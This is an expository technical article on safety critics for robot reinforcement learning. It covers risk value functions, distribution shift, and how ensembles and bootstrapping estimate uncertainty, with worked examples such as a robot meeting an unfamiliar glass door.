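# Ensemble, dropout and Bayesian uncertainty estimates for safety critics

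## Safety critics and how they judge danger

A safety critic is a learned model that estimates how likely a robot or other machine is to come to harm if it takes a given action in its present situation. It usually sits between the program that chooses actions and the motors that carry them out, and it blocks actions with a high estimate. The estimate comes from a neural network, a mathematical function whose many weights engineers adjust until its outputs fit recorded experience. The network returns a number for any input, including inputs that resemble nothing in the record. Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian output layers estimate how uncertain that number is, so that the robot can slow down, stop or hand over control when little recorded experience supports it.

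### Reinforcement learning with a cost signal

Safety critics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a state $s$ (say, a camera image and the positions of its joints) and takes an action $a$, and the environment changes to a new state. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that picks the actions, and in robotics it is often a neural network. A reward after each step measures progress on the task, and training changes the policy to collect more reward over time.

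Nothing in this arrangement keeps the agent from causing damage. Designers therefore add a cost signal $c$, which equals 1 in a state that violates a safety constraint (for example, a robot arm has hit an obstacle or a legged robot has fallen) and 0 otherwise. This signal is easy to provide. A contact switch on the bumper is enough to detect collisions, for instance. But the signal changes to 1 only after the damage has happened, and the agent needs a warning several steps earlier, while a different action could still help. A safety critic learns to give this warning from a record of past violations.

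### The value of future danger

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, defined the critic as a discounted probability of failure, and recent work such as Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, keeps essentially the same definition:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t,a_t\right]$$

The expectation averages over everything that could happen if the agent takes action $a_t$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant violations count for less. Because an episode ends at its first violation, at most one term of the sum is nonzero, and a violation $k$ steps ahead contributes $\gamma^k$. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL* that with $\gamma=1$ the expected sum is the probability that a violation ever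 happens.

Nobody can compute that infinite sum directly for a real robot. What makes the critic learnable is that the sum obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the risk now to the risk one step later:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

If the current state is a violation, then $c_t=1$, the factor $(1-c_t)$ removes all later terms, and the risk is exactly 1. Violations are in this sense absorbing. In any other state, the risk is the discounted risk of what comes next.

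Training the critic requires only single recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a cost and the next state. For each step, the training program draws a next action from the policy and evaluates the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the critic. The result is the temporal-difference target. The program then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between the critic's output and this target. Over many adjustments, the cost of 1 recorded at the crash raises the critic's estimates for the states and actions that led to it.

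How far back the risk from a crash spreads depends on $\gamma$. In their simplest navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.8 and treated anything above 0.3 as too risky. A crash that is certain to happen in five steps then scores $0.8^5\approx 0.33$, which is above the threshold, while one that is certain in six steps scores 0.26 and passes. These settings give a lookahead of five steps for certain crashes and fewer for probable ones. A larger $\gamma$ extends the lookahead, but the same experiments showed that very high values spread risk over so much of the space that safe and dangerous states become hard to tell apart.

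### Blocking or replacing an action

Srinivasan and colleagues built their critic into a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). SQRL takes a handful of candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none passes, it picks the least risky candidate. Raising the threshold allows riskier actions. In a simulated world with two lava pits, an agent with $\epsilon=0.05$ took the long way around the pits, while one with $\epsilon=0.2$ went straight between them.

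SQRL trains its safety critic where failures are tolerable, then uses it to help keep the agent safe while the agent learns a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to run at 0.4 metres per second. An agent without the critic fell about three times as often.

Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, replaces a risky action instead of searching for a milder version of it. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained only to lower the critic's risk estimate, takes over. The critic's training starts with a dataset of deliberate accidents. For the simplest navigation task, the researchers placed the agent at random spots, steered it into the nearest obstacle, and recorded 8,000 steps, 455 of them with violations.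 Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many task successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times as many on a physical surgical robot.

Both methods work, and both depend on a single number. Recovery RL trains two copies of its critic and uses the higher of their outputs to avoid underestimating danger, but it does not use the gap between them in its decision.

### Other ways to build the prediction

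A safety critic can also be a classifier with a fixed horizon, rather than a value function trained on temporal differences. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) cut recorded flights and drives into stretches of $H$ steps and labelled each stretch 1 if it contained a collision and 0 otherwise. They then trained a network to predict the label from the current camera image and the planned controls, using cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions. For their simulated quadrotor, $H$ was six steps of 0.2 seconds each, or 1.2 seconds of flight.

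The classifier's labels are observed outcomes, whereas a temporal-difference target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. However, the classifier can't detect dangers beyond its horizon. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use this form for legged robots, which may fall only several steps after scuffing a foot, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They found that longer horizons let the critic detect more of these delayed falls but make it harder to train, and overcautious when conditions change.

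A critic can also use a world model, a learned model that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how actions change it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a classifier marks some internal states as failures, and a value function learns which states lead to them, using only futures simulated by the world model. The value function outputs a safety margin rather than a probability. A negative margin means that the robot will fail even if it takes the best available actions, whereas $Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}$ measures the danger of continuing with the current policy.

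### An unfamiliar glass door

A delivery robot in an office corridor might use a temporal-difference critic with a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. Its training data contains thousands of steps among plaster walls, furniture and open doorways. When the robot heads for a wall two steps away, the critic correctly returns 0.64 and the filter blocks the action. In open corridor, the critic returns 0.02 and the robot continues.

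One night someone fits a glass door across the corridor and closes it. The record contains no glass doors. From two steps away, the correct value for driving forward is again 0.64, but the critic returns 0.02, far below 0.3, so the filter does not act. One step away, the correct value is 0.8, but the critic still returns 0.02, and the robot hits the glass.

Nothing in the training went wrong. With $N$ recorded steps and targets $y_i$, the loss that training minimised was

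$$J(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{Q}_{\phi}(s_i,a_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the network. The door appears in none of the $N$ terms. One setting of the weights might give 0.02 at the door and another 0.9, and if the two agree on everything in the record, the loss is the same for both. Which of them comes out of training depends on the architecture of the network, its initial weights and the way it happens to extend patterns from familiar images to a strange one.

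This is a general feature of learning from examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the training loss as an estimate of average error over a population of cases. They note that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, which she cannot learn from an average. Likewise, a critic's average error does not show how reliable its estimate is for the robot at the door.

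Building pessimism into the loss gives only limited help here. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) added a term that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the record. Agents trained this way had up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures during training than agents trained with earlier methods. But the term averages over recorded states, so it also leaves out the glass door. Some of the pessimism may carry over to new states through the shared weights, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

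### Distribution shift

The door example is a case of distribution shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data. Safety critics are unusually exposed to this because data from dangerous situations are hard to collect, and a policy that is still learning keeps reaching states that its earlier versions did not.

Even during training, a temporal-difference critic may have to estimate values for state-action pairs missing from its data, because its targets use the value of the next state paired with an action from the current policy. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the target takes the maximum over next actions. The maximum selects overestimated values, and the policy learns to seek rewards that do not exist.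 In a safety critic, the corresponding error is an underestimate of risk. An underestimate at the next step carries into the current step's target, and a filter that admits actions with low risk scores selects for these errors.

Fixed-horizon classifiers avoid the faulty targets but are still affected by distribution shift. Kahn and colleagues warn that such a classifier cannot give meaningful predictions for completely novel inputs and may rate an unsafe environment as safe. World models have this problem too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that learned dynamics suffer from shift in much the same way as value functions. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a small simulated car, with no examples of the car entering one particular failure zone. When an imagined sequence of actions drove the car into that zone, the model's next prediction showed the car safe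 in a different place. A filter that relies on such predictions will treat the zone as harmless.

Under the safety theorem in the original SQRL work, every policy the agent passes through while learning the new task stays within the risk threshold. One of the theorem's assumptions is that the earlier training data cover all the states and actions the agent will meet later. The glass door breaks that assumption, and Srinivasan and colleagues name such out-of-distribution queries as a subject for future work.

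Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. In a simulated task of pulling a block from among others, it was active in over 95 per cent of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. On the physical robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was active in none of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger. The result doesn't establish whether the critic failed because the images were unfamiliar or because it was poor at judging even familiar ones.

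Shithil and Liu tested the effect of shift more directly. They trained a SQRL-style critic with a single output and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe runs it catches and the share of safe runs it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. On a simulated block-pulling task, the critic's score fell from 0.85 in familiar conditions to 0.66 after they changed the visuals and layout. On a real arm plugging in a USB connector, it fell from 0.70 to 0.58 when they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shift does not explain every failure, since the critic scored only 0.52 in familiar conditions on a third task, carrying a nut to a peg.

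### What a single number leaves out

In the corridor example, the critic returned 0.02 both in the open stretch and at the glass door. The first estimate might be based on thousands of passes, a few of which ended in a bump because somebody stepped out of an office, but no data supported the second.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, as in a coin toss, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example is a person who does not know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A risk of 0.02 can express the chance that somebody steps out of an office, but it cannot show that the critic has never had data on a glass door. Designers who want the robot to brake at the door need a second number for this uncertainty. They have to compute it with the same kind of network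 and from the same record, which has no data on the door. It is therefore unclear whether the second number can show that the risk estimate should not be trusted.

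## What an uncertainty signal must do to flag an unlearned state

The second number should be high wherever the data do not support the risk estimate. The robot compares it with a threshold and, above that threshold, flags the state and behaves more cautiously. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, made the case for this design with a vehicle that drives among pedestrians. No simulation can contain everything that pedestrians might do, so they want the vehicle to recognise whatever is new to its model by a high uncertainty and to keep a larger distance. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

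1. The uncertainty estimate rises where training data are missing.
2. What rises is missing knowledge, not chance in the outcome.
3. Where the estimate is low, the critic's risk prediction is right.
4. The robot can act safely on the flag.

If any of these is false, the argument fails. If the estimate stays low at the glass door, the robot drives into it. If the estimate responds to chance, the robot brakes at every doorway where people sometimes step out. Designers who raise the threshold to prevent this braking may also lose the flag at the glass door. If the critic is wrong in states where the estimate is low, the robot crashes without a flag. Lütjens and colleagues saw a hint of such trouble in their tests, where the uncertainty did not rise significantly for uncooperative pedestrians even though the training data contained only cooperative ones.

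A safe action is not always available when a critic flags a state. A robot in an empty corridor can stop, but Lütjens and colleagues note that stopping on a highway is not always safe. A fallback policy can also be unreliable in states it has not learned. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tested learned filters that hand control to a fallback policy when they predict danger. The fallback had trained mainly on states where the normal controller was about to enter the unsafe set. One filter switched so readily that the fallback had to act in states it had not learned, and the violation rate was 22 per cent, against 2 per cent for another filter and 46 per cent for the normal controller alone. These filters responded to predicted danger rather than uncertainty, but an uncertainty flag hands over control in unfamiliar states by design,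 and those states may be unfamiliar to the fallback too.

### Three kinds of unlearned state

At the glass door, the input itself is unfamiliar. Most uncertainty estimates aim at this case.

In other states, the input is familiar but the data lack the dangerous outcome. Suppose the robot passed a storeroom door 3,000 times during data collection and the door never swung open. The critic learns a risk near 0, and thousands of consistent examples also lower its uncertainty. Yet 3,000 passes without an accident are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an accident rate of about 1 in 1,000. Training can also create such gaps. As a policy improves, violations become rare. Ju and colleagues warn that the critic's training data can then drift towards safe examples, so that the critic forgets failures it had already learned. They store safe and unsafe steps separately so the critic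 can keep training on both.

An action's consequences can also change while the input looks the same. If a cleaner puts clear wax on the corridor floor overnight, the morning camera image is unchanged, but the robot needs twice the distance to stop. Robot arms face the same problem with objects. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) evaluates the outcomes of planned actions on a box, and warns that the evaluation loses its relevance if the box's physical properties differ greatly from those assumed.

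An estimate computed from the input alone cannot detect such a change. After training, the weights $\phi$ stay the same, and the uncertainty is a function $u_\phi(s,a)$ of the state and the action. The wax changes the probabilities of the next state from $P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)$ to $P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)$, but $u_\phi$ contains neither of them. The same image and action therefore give the same uncertainty on both mornings, and any threshold low enough to flag the waxed floor would have flagged the unwaxed floor too. (An estimate that relies on random sampling varies from run to run, but its distribution is the same before and after.)

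To detect the wax, the robot needs information about what its actions did. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that keeps estimating a world model's prediction errors during operation and plans for the worst future that errors of that size allow. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses observed prediction errors to adjust the threshold at which its filter takes over. Both filters become stricter only after an error, so the robot must first skid a little. Designers could instead include the last second of motion in the critic's input so that a skid would make the input unfamiliar, but this also works only once the robot has begun to slide.

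### Novelty and error

The waxed floor is a familiar input on which the critic is wrong. The opposite also happens: a critic can be right about something it has never encountered. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the two questions by defining the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs on which its output matches the true answer $\Omega(x)$:

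$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x\in\mathcal{X}\mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Whether an input is novel depends only on the training data, whereas whether it is in scope depends on the particular network. For a safety critic, which returns a risk and not a class label, a sensible reading of "right" is that the estimate falls on the correct side of the risk threshold. This gives four combinations:

| | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
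|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Driving at a plaster wall: high risk, and the robot would hit it | Turning away late on waxed floor: low risk, but the robot slides into the wall |
| Novel input | Driving at a wall that someone has just painted green: high risk, and the robot would hit it | Driving at the closed glass door: low risk, but the robot hits it |

A perfect novelty detector flags everything in the bottom row, but the robot needs flags for everything in the right-hand column. Flagging the green wall wastes time, and failing to flag the waxed floor leads to a collision. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* criticizes the filter of Seo and colleagues for the first kind of error, because it treats regions with unfamiliar dynamics as failures and so keeps the robot out of some that are safe.

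A model can also make errors on familiar inputs when nothing in the world has changed. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, one image classifier misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a similar danger for aircraft, in which a camera image may look valid and produce a confident output even though the network's internal representation lacks the features its prediction normally relies on.

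Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels, and counted how many of a classifier's errors it would catch across 27 sets of novel images and two network designs. When the novel images belonged to new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93 per cent, so the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most of these tests. The share was lower still when the novelty came from blur, changed brightness or deliberate attacks on the network. In those tests the detector also rejected many correct predictions. At one level of added brightness, for instance, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent, so it still classified most of the altered images correctly.

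With new classes, every rejection was justified because a classifier cannot correctly label a class it doesn't have. A safety critic, however, can correctly estimate the risk of an object that was absent from its training data, for example as 0.64. Benchmarks with new classes therefore understate how often a novelty detector would stop a robot needlessly. The distinction between novelty and error has since spread to work on certifying aircraft systems, where *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats novelty as, at best, a rough proxy for error.

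### Measuring a detector

Researchers score detectors by counting true and false positives ($TP$, $FP$) and true and false negatives ($TN$, $FN$). A positive may be an unsafe run, a novel input or a wrong prediction, and the same detector can score very differently on each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negatives that it leaves alone. Balanced accuracy (BA) is their average:

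$$\text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{TNR}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP},\qquad \text{BA}=\frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}$$

All three depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used AUROC to measure separately how well detectors identify novel images and wrong predictions, across 56 image classifiers that differed only in how they had been trained. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics of the network's intermediate layers, separated novel from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.90. It scored 0.50, or chance level, at separating wrong from right predictions on familiar images. The simplest detector, which uses the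 classifier's highest class probability, scored 0.85 on errors. But its AUROC for novelty fell from 0.91 to 0.68 when the familiar images were ones the classifier had got wrong, because the classifier gave those low confidence too. A designer who picks a detector by its novelty score may therefore get one that is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar inputs.

A ranking is not yet a probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by their stated probability and compares the mean stated probability $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the share $\bar y_b$ of cases in which the event occurred. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 0 or 1:

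$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\right|,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Lower is better for both.

A signal can rank states perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If 10 of 100 states are unlearned and a detector gives those 10 a probability of 0.51 and the rest 0.50, every unlearned state ranks above every other state, so the AUROC is 1. But the mean predicted probability is about 0.50 and the true share of unlearned states is 0.10, which gives an ECE of 0.40. A detector that returns 0.10 for every state is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot distinguish any two states.

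Real critics show the same split between ranking and calibration. On the USB task of Shithil and Liu, an ensemble had an AUROC of 0.88 in familiar conditions but an ECE of 0.38. Designers who choose the threshold by trying out values on recorded runs need only a good ranking, but the size of the number matters if it enters a further calculation. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes a controller that turns uncertainty about a robot's measurements into an error bound and keeps the robot safe within that bound. An ensemble separated unfamiliar measurements from familiar ones more clearly than a rival estimator did, but its high values made the bound so large that the robot never left the start.

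### When unlearned states are rare

The rates above don't tell an operator how often an alarm will be right. That also depends on how common unlearned states are, a share that Krumpl and colleagues write as $\pi$ and treat as unknown before deployment. Suppose that 1 state in 1,000 is unlearned and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these, with false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925, which would be an excellent result in most of this literature. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged state is unlearned is

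$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})}=\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.05}\approx 0.018$$

If one state in 1,000 is unlearned, and a signal flags 90 per cent of unlearned states and 5 per cent of learned ones, about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. A robot that makes ten decisions per second passes through 100,000 states in less than three hours. The signal would correctly flag 90 of them, miss 10 and raise 4,995 false alarms. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, since successive camera images are alike, but the robot would still be needlessly cautious 5 per cent of the time. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

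Test sets can hide this problem because they often contain a far higher share of positives than a working day does. Shithil and Liu, for example, set their thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. On such a balanced set, a detector with the rates above would be right in 95 per cent of its alarms. Average precision, which averages the share of correct alarms over the possible thresholds, is more sensitive than AUROC to rare positives. Under shifted conditions, Shithil and Liu's ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89 but an average precision of only 0.21.

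### Can a trained classifier detect novelty at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and thresholds will not fix novelty detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's features (the activations in the network's last hidden layer) lie from those of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the network's predicted label is. A novelty detector should instead estimate whether the input comes from a different distribution, but training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what is needed for this estimate.

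Li and colleagues' simplest experiment shows the problem with relying on features. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two largely overlapped, and a standard distance measure detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Larger networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. To measure it, they trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and novel images, which no real detector could do, and used its error as a lower bound for all detectors that rely on those features. For the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, the bound was still above 5 per cent on a difficult test.

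Label uncertainty can be high on familiar inputs and low on novel ones. Photographs that contain several objects are ambiguous even when they come from the training distribution, and the uncertainty scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were often confident about pictures of striped textures, a class they had never trained on, and the scores identified these as novel no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted about two thirds of the novel ones.

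The size of the problem depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers trained on a single type of image. With the same 95 per cent threshold, one detector accepted 1 per cent of images from other domains but 81 per cent of images of new classes from the same domain. A robot that works in one building is closer to the harder case, because a new object appears under the same lights, in front of the same walls and through the same camera.

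Adding a class for "anything else" does not solve this unless the designers can anticipate the novel inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as novel but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Bayes' rule shows the same difficulty. The probability that an input $x$ is novel depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{novel})/p(x)$, but the training data contain information only about the denominator. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend a likelihood ratio as the principled approach, but using it still requires someone to specify $p(x\mid\text{novel})$.

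*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues without disputing their argument. It traces poor results on another benchmark to a mistake in building it, which left one of the trained classes among the supposedly novel images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some poor scores in the field therefore come from faulty benchmarks, but Li and colleagues' own benchmarks did not have this flaw. The results of Krumpl and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the broadest version of the critique, because GRAM detected novelty fairly well in classifiers not trained for that purpose.

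Safety critics share only part of this problem, because their uncertainty is about a risk rather than a choice between labels, and they need to detect errors more than novelty. But the overlap of features affects them fully. Training on walls and open doorways doesn't require a critic to learn the faint reflections that distinguish a closed glass door from an empty corridor. If the critic computes the same features for both, any uncertainty computed from those features will also be the same.

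Li and colleagues extend their criticism to epistemic uncertainty, including estimates from ensembles. They argue that with unlimited training data, uncertainty about the network's weights vanishes, although novel inputs still exist. To demonstrate this, they put a probability distribution over the weights of a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and found that detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew. In that setting, enough data determine every weight. Full networks are more flexible, so they can agree everywhere in the record and still disagree at the glass door, if training makes them different enough.

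## Ensembles and bootstrapping

A critic's prediction at the glass door depends partly on random details of its training. An ensemble uses this variation to estimate uncertainty. Engineers train several critics on the same record and measure how much their predictions differ.

### From several critics to one uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made this a standard recipe for neural networks. For a safety critic, it has three steps:

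1. Set up $M$ networks with the same architecture and give each its own random initial weights. Five networks are a common choice.
2. Train each network separately, presenting the recorded steps in a different random order. Some versions also give each network a different sample of the record.
3. In operation, pass the current state and action to all the networks, and compute the mean and the spread of their outputs:

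$$\bar{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat{Q}_m(s,a),\qquad \sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat{Q}_m(s,a)-\bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2}$$

Suppose five critics return 0.02, 0.10, 0.65, 0.03 and 0.40 at the glass door. Their mean is 0.24, which is below the risk threshold of 0.3, so a filter using only the mean would let the robot drive on. But their standard deviation is 0.25. In the open corridor, where all five return between 0.01 and 0.03, it is less than 0.01, so a threshold of 0.1 on the standard deviation would flag the door but not the corridor.

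In the original method, each network also predicts how noisy the outcome is, and the total variance is the average of these noise predictions plus the squared spread of the networks' predictions of the outcome. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, this gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of five networks alone. But safety critics often use only the spread. For example, the ensemble that Shithil and Liu tested estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among five independently initialized critics.

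Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The predictions for letters became less certain as the ensemble grew, which is what a designer wants when a safety critic receives an input unlike its training data. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to value functions, which include temporal-difference critics, to help an agent explore. At the start of each game, the agent picked one of ten value functions at random and followed it to the end, so it tried whatever that function rated highly. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human performance about 30 per cent faster on average than an agent with a single value function. Osband and colleagues remarked that disagreement among the value functions could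 also be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. *BCPPO* (2026) uses disagreement for this purpose by training several critics to predict future cost and penalising the policy for actions on which they disagree.

### Why the members differ away from the data

Training pushes every member towards the same targets on the recorded steps, so their predictions there become similar. Elsewhere, nothing in the loss holds them together. A linear model shows the mechanism exactly. Let the prediction be $w^\top x$, with more weights than training examples. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes $w$ only by adding multiples of training inputs. The part of $w$ at right angles to all those inputs therefore keeps its random initial value. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the members fit the data equally well, but at a new input $x$ the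 variance of their predictions is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\alpha^2\lVert P x\rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ at right angles to every training input. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives this formula and draws an uncomfortable conclusion from it. The spread is leftover initialization noise. It is zero on the training data and positive in directions the data never covered, as a designer would hope, but its size depends on a training setting. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the standard deviation at the glass door, although the robot knows no more and no less about glass.

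Weight decay, a common training penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, can even remove the spread between members. In the linear model, it leaves a single best solution, which every member reaches wherever it started. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that a plain ensemble then expresses no uncertainty. Deep networks have many good solutions, so ensemble members usually differ, but no theorem guarantees that they differ enough.

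Temporal-difference learning can help keep ensemble members diverse. If each member computes its targets from its own predictions, a small initial difference between members at one state feeds into their targets for earlier states. Osband and colleagues suggest this as a reason why random initial weights alone kept their value functions diverse, but they warn that random initialization will not work in every situation.

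An ensemble never compares a new input with the recorded ones, so it flags the glass door only if its members happen to extrapolate differently there. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out that if the members of an ensemble of networks standing in for engineering simulations converge to similar solutions, the spread is narrow even where their common prediction is wrong.

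### Resampling the record

Designers can make the members more different by giving each its own version of the data. The bootstrap, a classical statistical method, draws $N$ steps at random from a record of $N$ steps and puts each one back before the next draw, so some steps appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given step appears at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, or about 63 per cent for a large record, so each member trains without roughly 37 per cent of the data.

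Experiments have given mixed results on whether resampling is worth the loss of data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse. In the Atari experiments with bootstrapped DQN, the amount of data that the value functions shared made so little difference that all ten were trained on all of it, without resampling.

Dwaracherla and colleagues explain part of the conflict. In their experiments, resampling added little when noise was about the same across inputs and the rest of the ensemble was well tuned. It helped when some inputs were much noisier than others, a condition they created by corrupting a quarter of the labels in some classes. A corridor robot is closer to the second case, because people often step out of some doorways but never use others.

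### Which part of the uncertainty an ensemble captures

A critic's prediction could have come out differently for two reasons: another random start, or another set of recorded drives. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much each contributes. Their measure uses entropy, $H(p)$, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 0 when the probability $p$ is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5. They trained networks on many resampled datasets $D$, with many random seeds $s$ for each, where the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The resulting estimate of epistemic uncertainty splits into two terms:

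$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[p]\right)-\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}[p]\right)\right]}_{\text{resampling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\!\left[H\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}[p]\right)-\mathbb{E}_{s}[H(p)]\right]}_{\text{seeds}}$$

The resampling term shows how much the seed-averaged prediction changes from one dataset to another, and the seeds term shows how much predictions vary between seeds on the same dataset. A plain ensemble keeps the full dataset and varies only the seed, so it can measure only the seeds term. In four classification tasks with photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the ensemble's estimate followed the seeds term closely, with rank correlations of 0.87 or more. The resampling term was between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the seeds term, so a plain ensemble misses roughly 17 to 35 per cent of their total.

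That is a respectable result for familiar inputs, but it is much weaker evidence about the glass door. Jain and Bates prove that their estimate approaches the correct Bayesian value as data accumulate, but they assume that the data eventually determine the model's weights. Data from driving past plaster walls never determine the answer for glass. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data, which would be poor advice for a robot that has no data on glass.

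Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, show why adding members to an ensemble has a limited effect. Averaging $M$ networks divides the variance due to randomness in training by $M$, but leaves the variance due to the choice of data unchanged. If the recorded drives were unrepresentative, averaging a hundred critics trained on them does not correct the resulting error, and the critics' spread does not measure it.

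### A record without failures

For a safety critic, the most important gap in the recorded data is missing failures. If no recorded step contains a violation, no resample contains one either. With a cost of 0 at every step, each temporal-difference target is $\gamma$ times the member's own next estimate, so the estimates shrink towards 0 during training. Every member then predicts almost no risk, and the spread between their estimates disappears.

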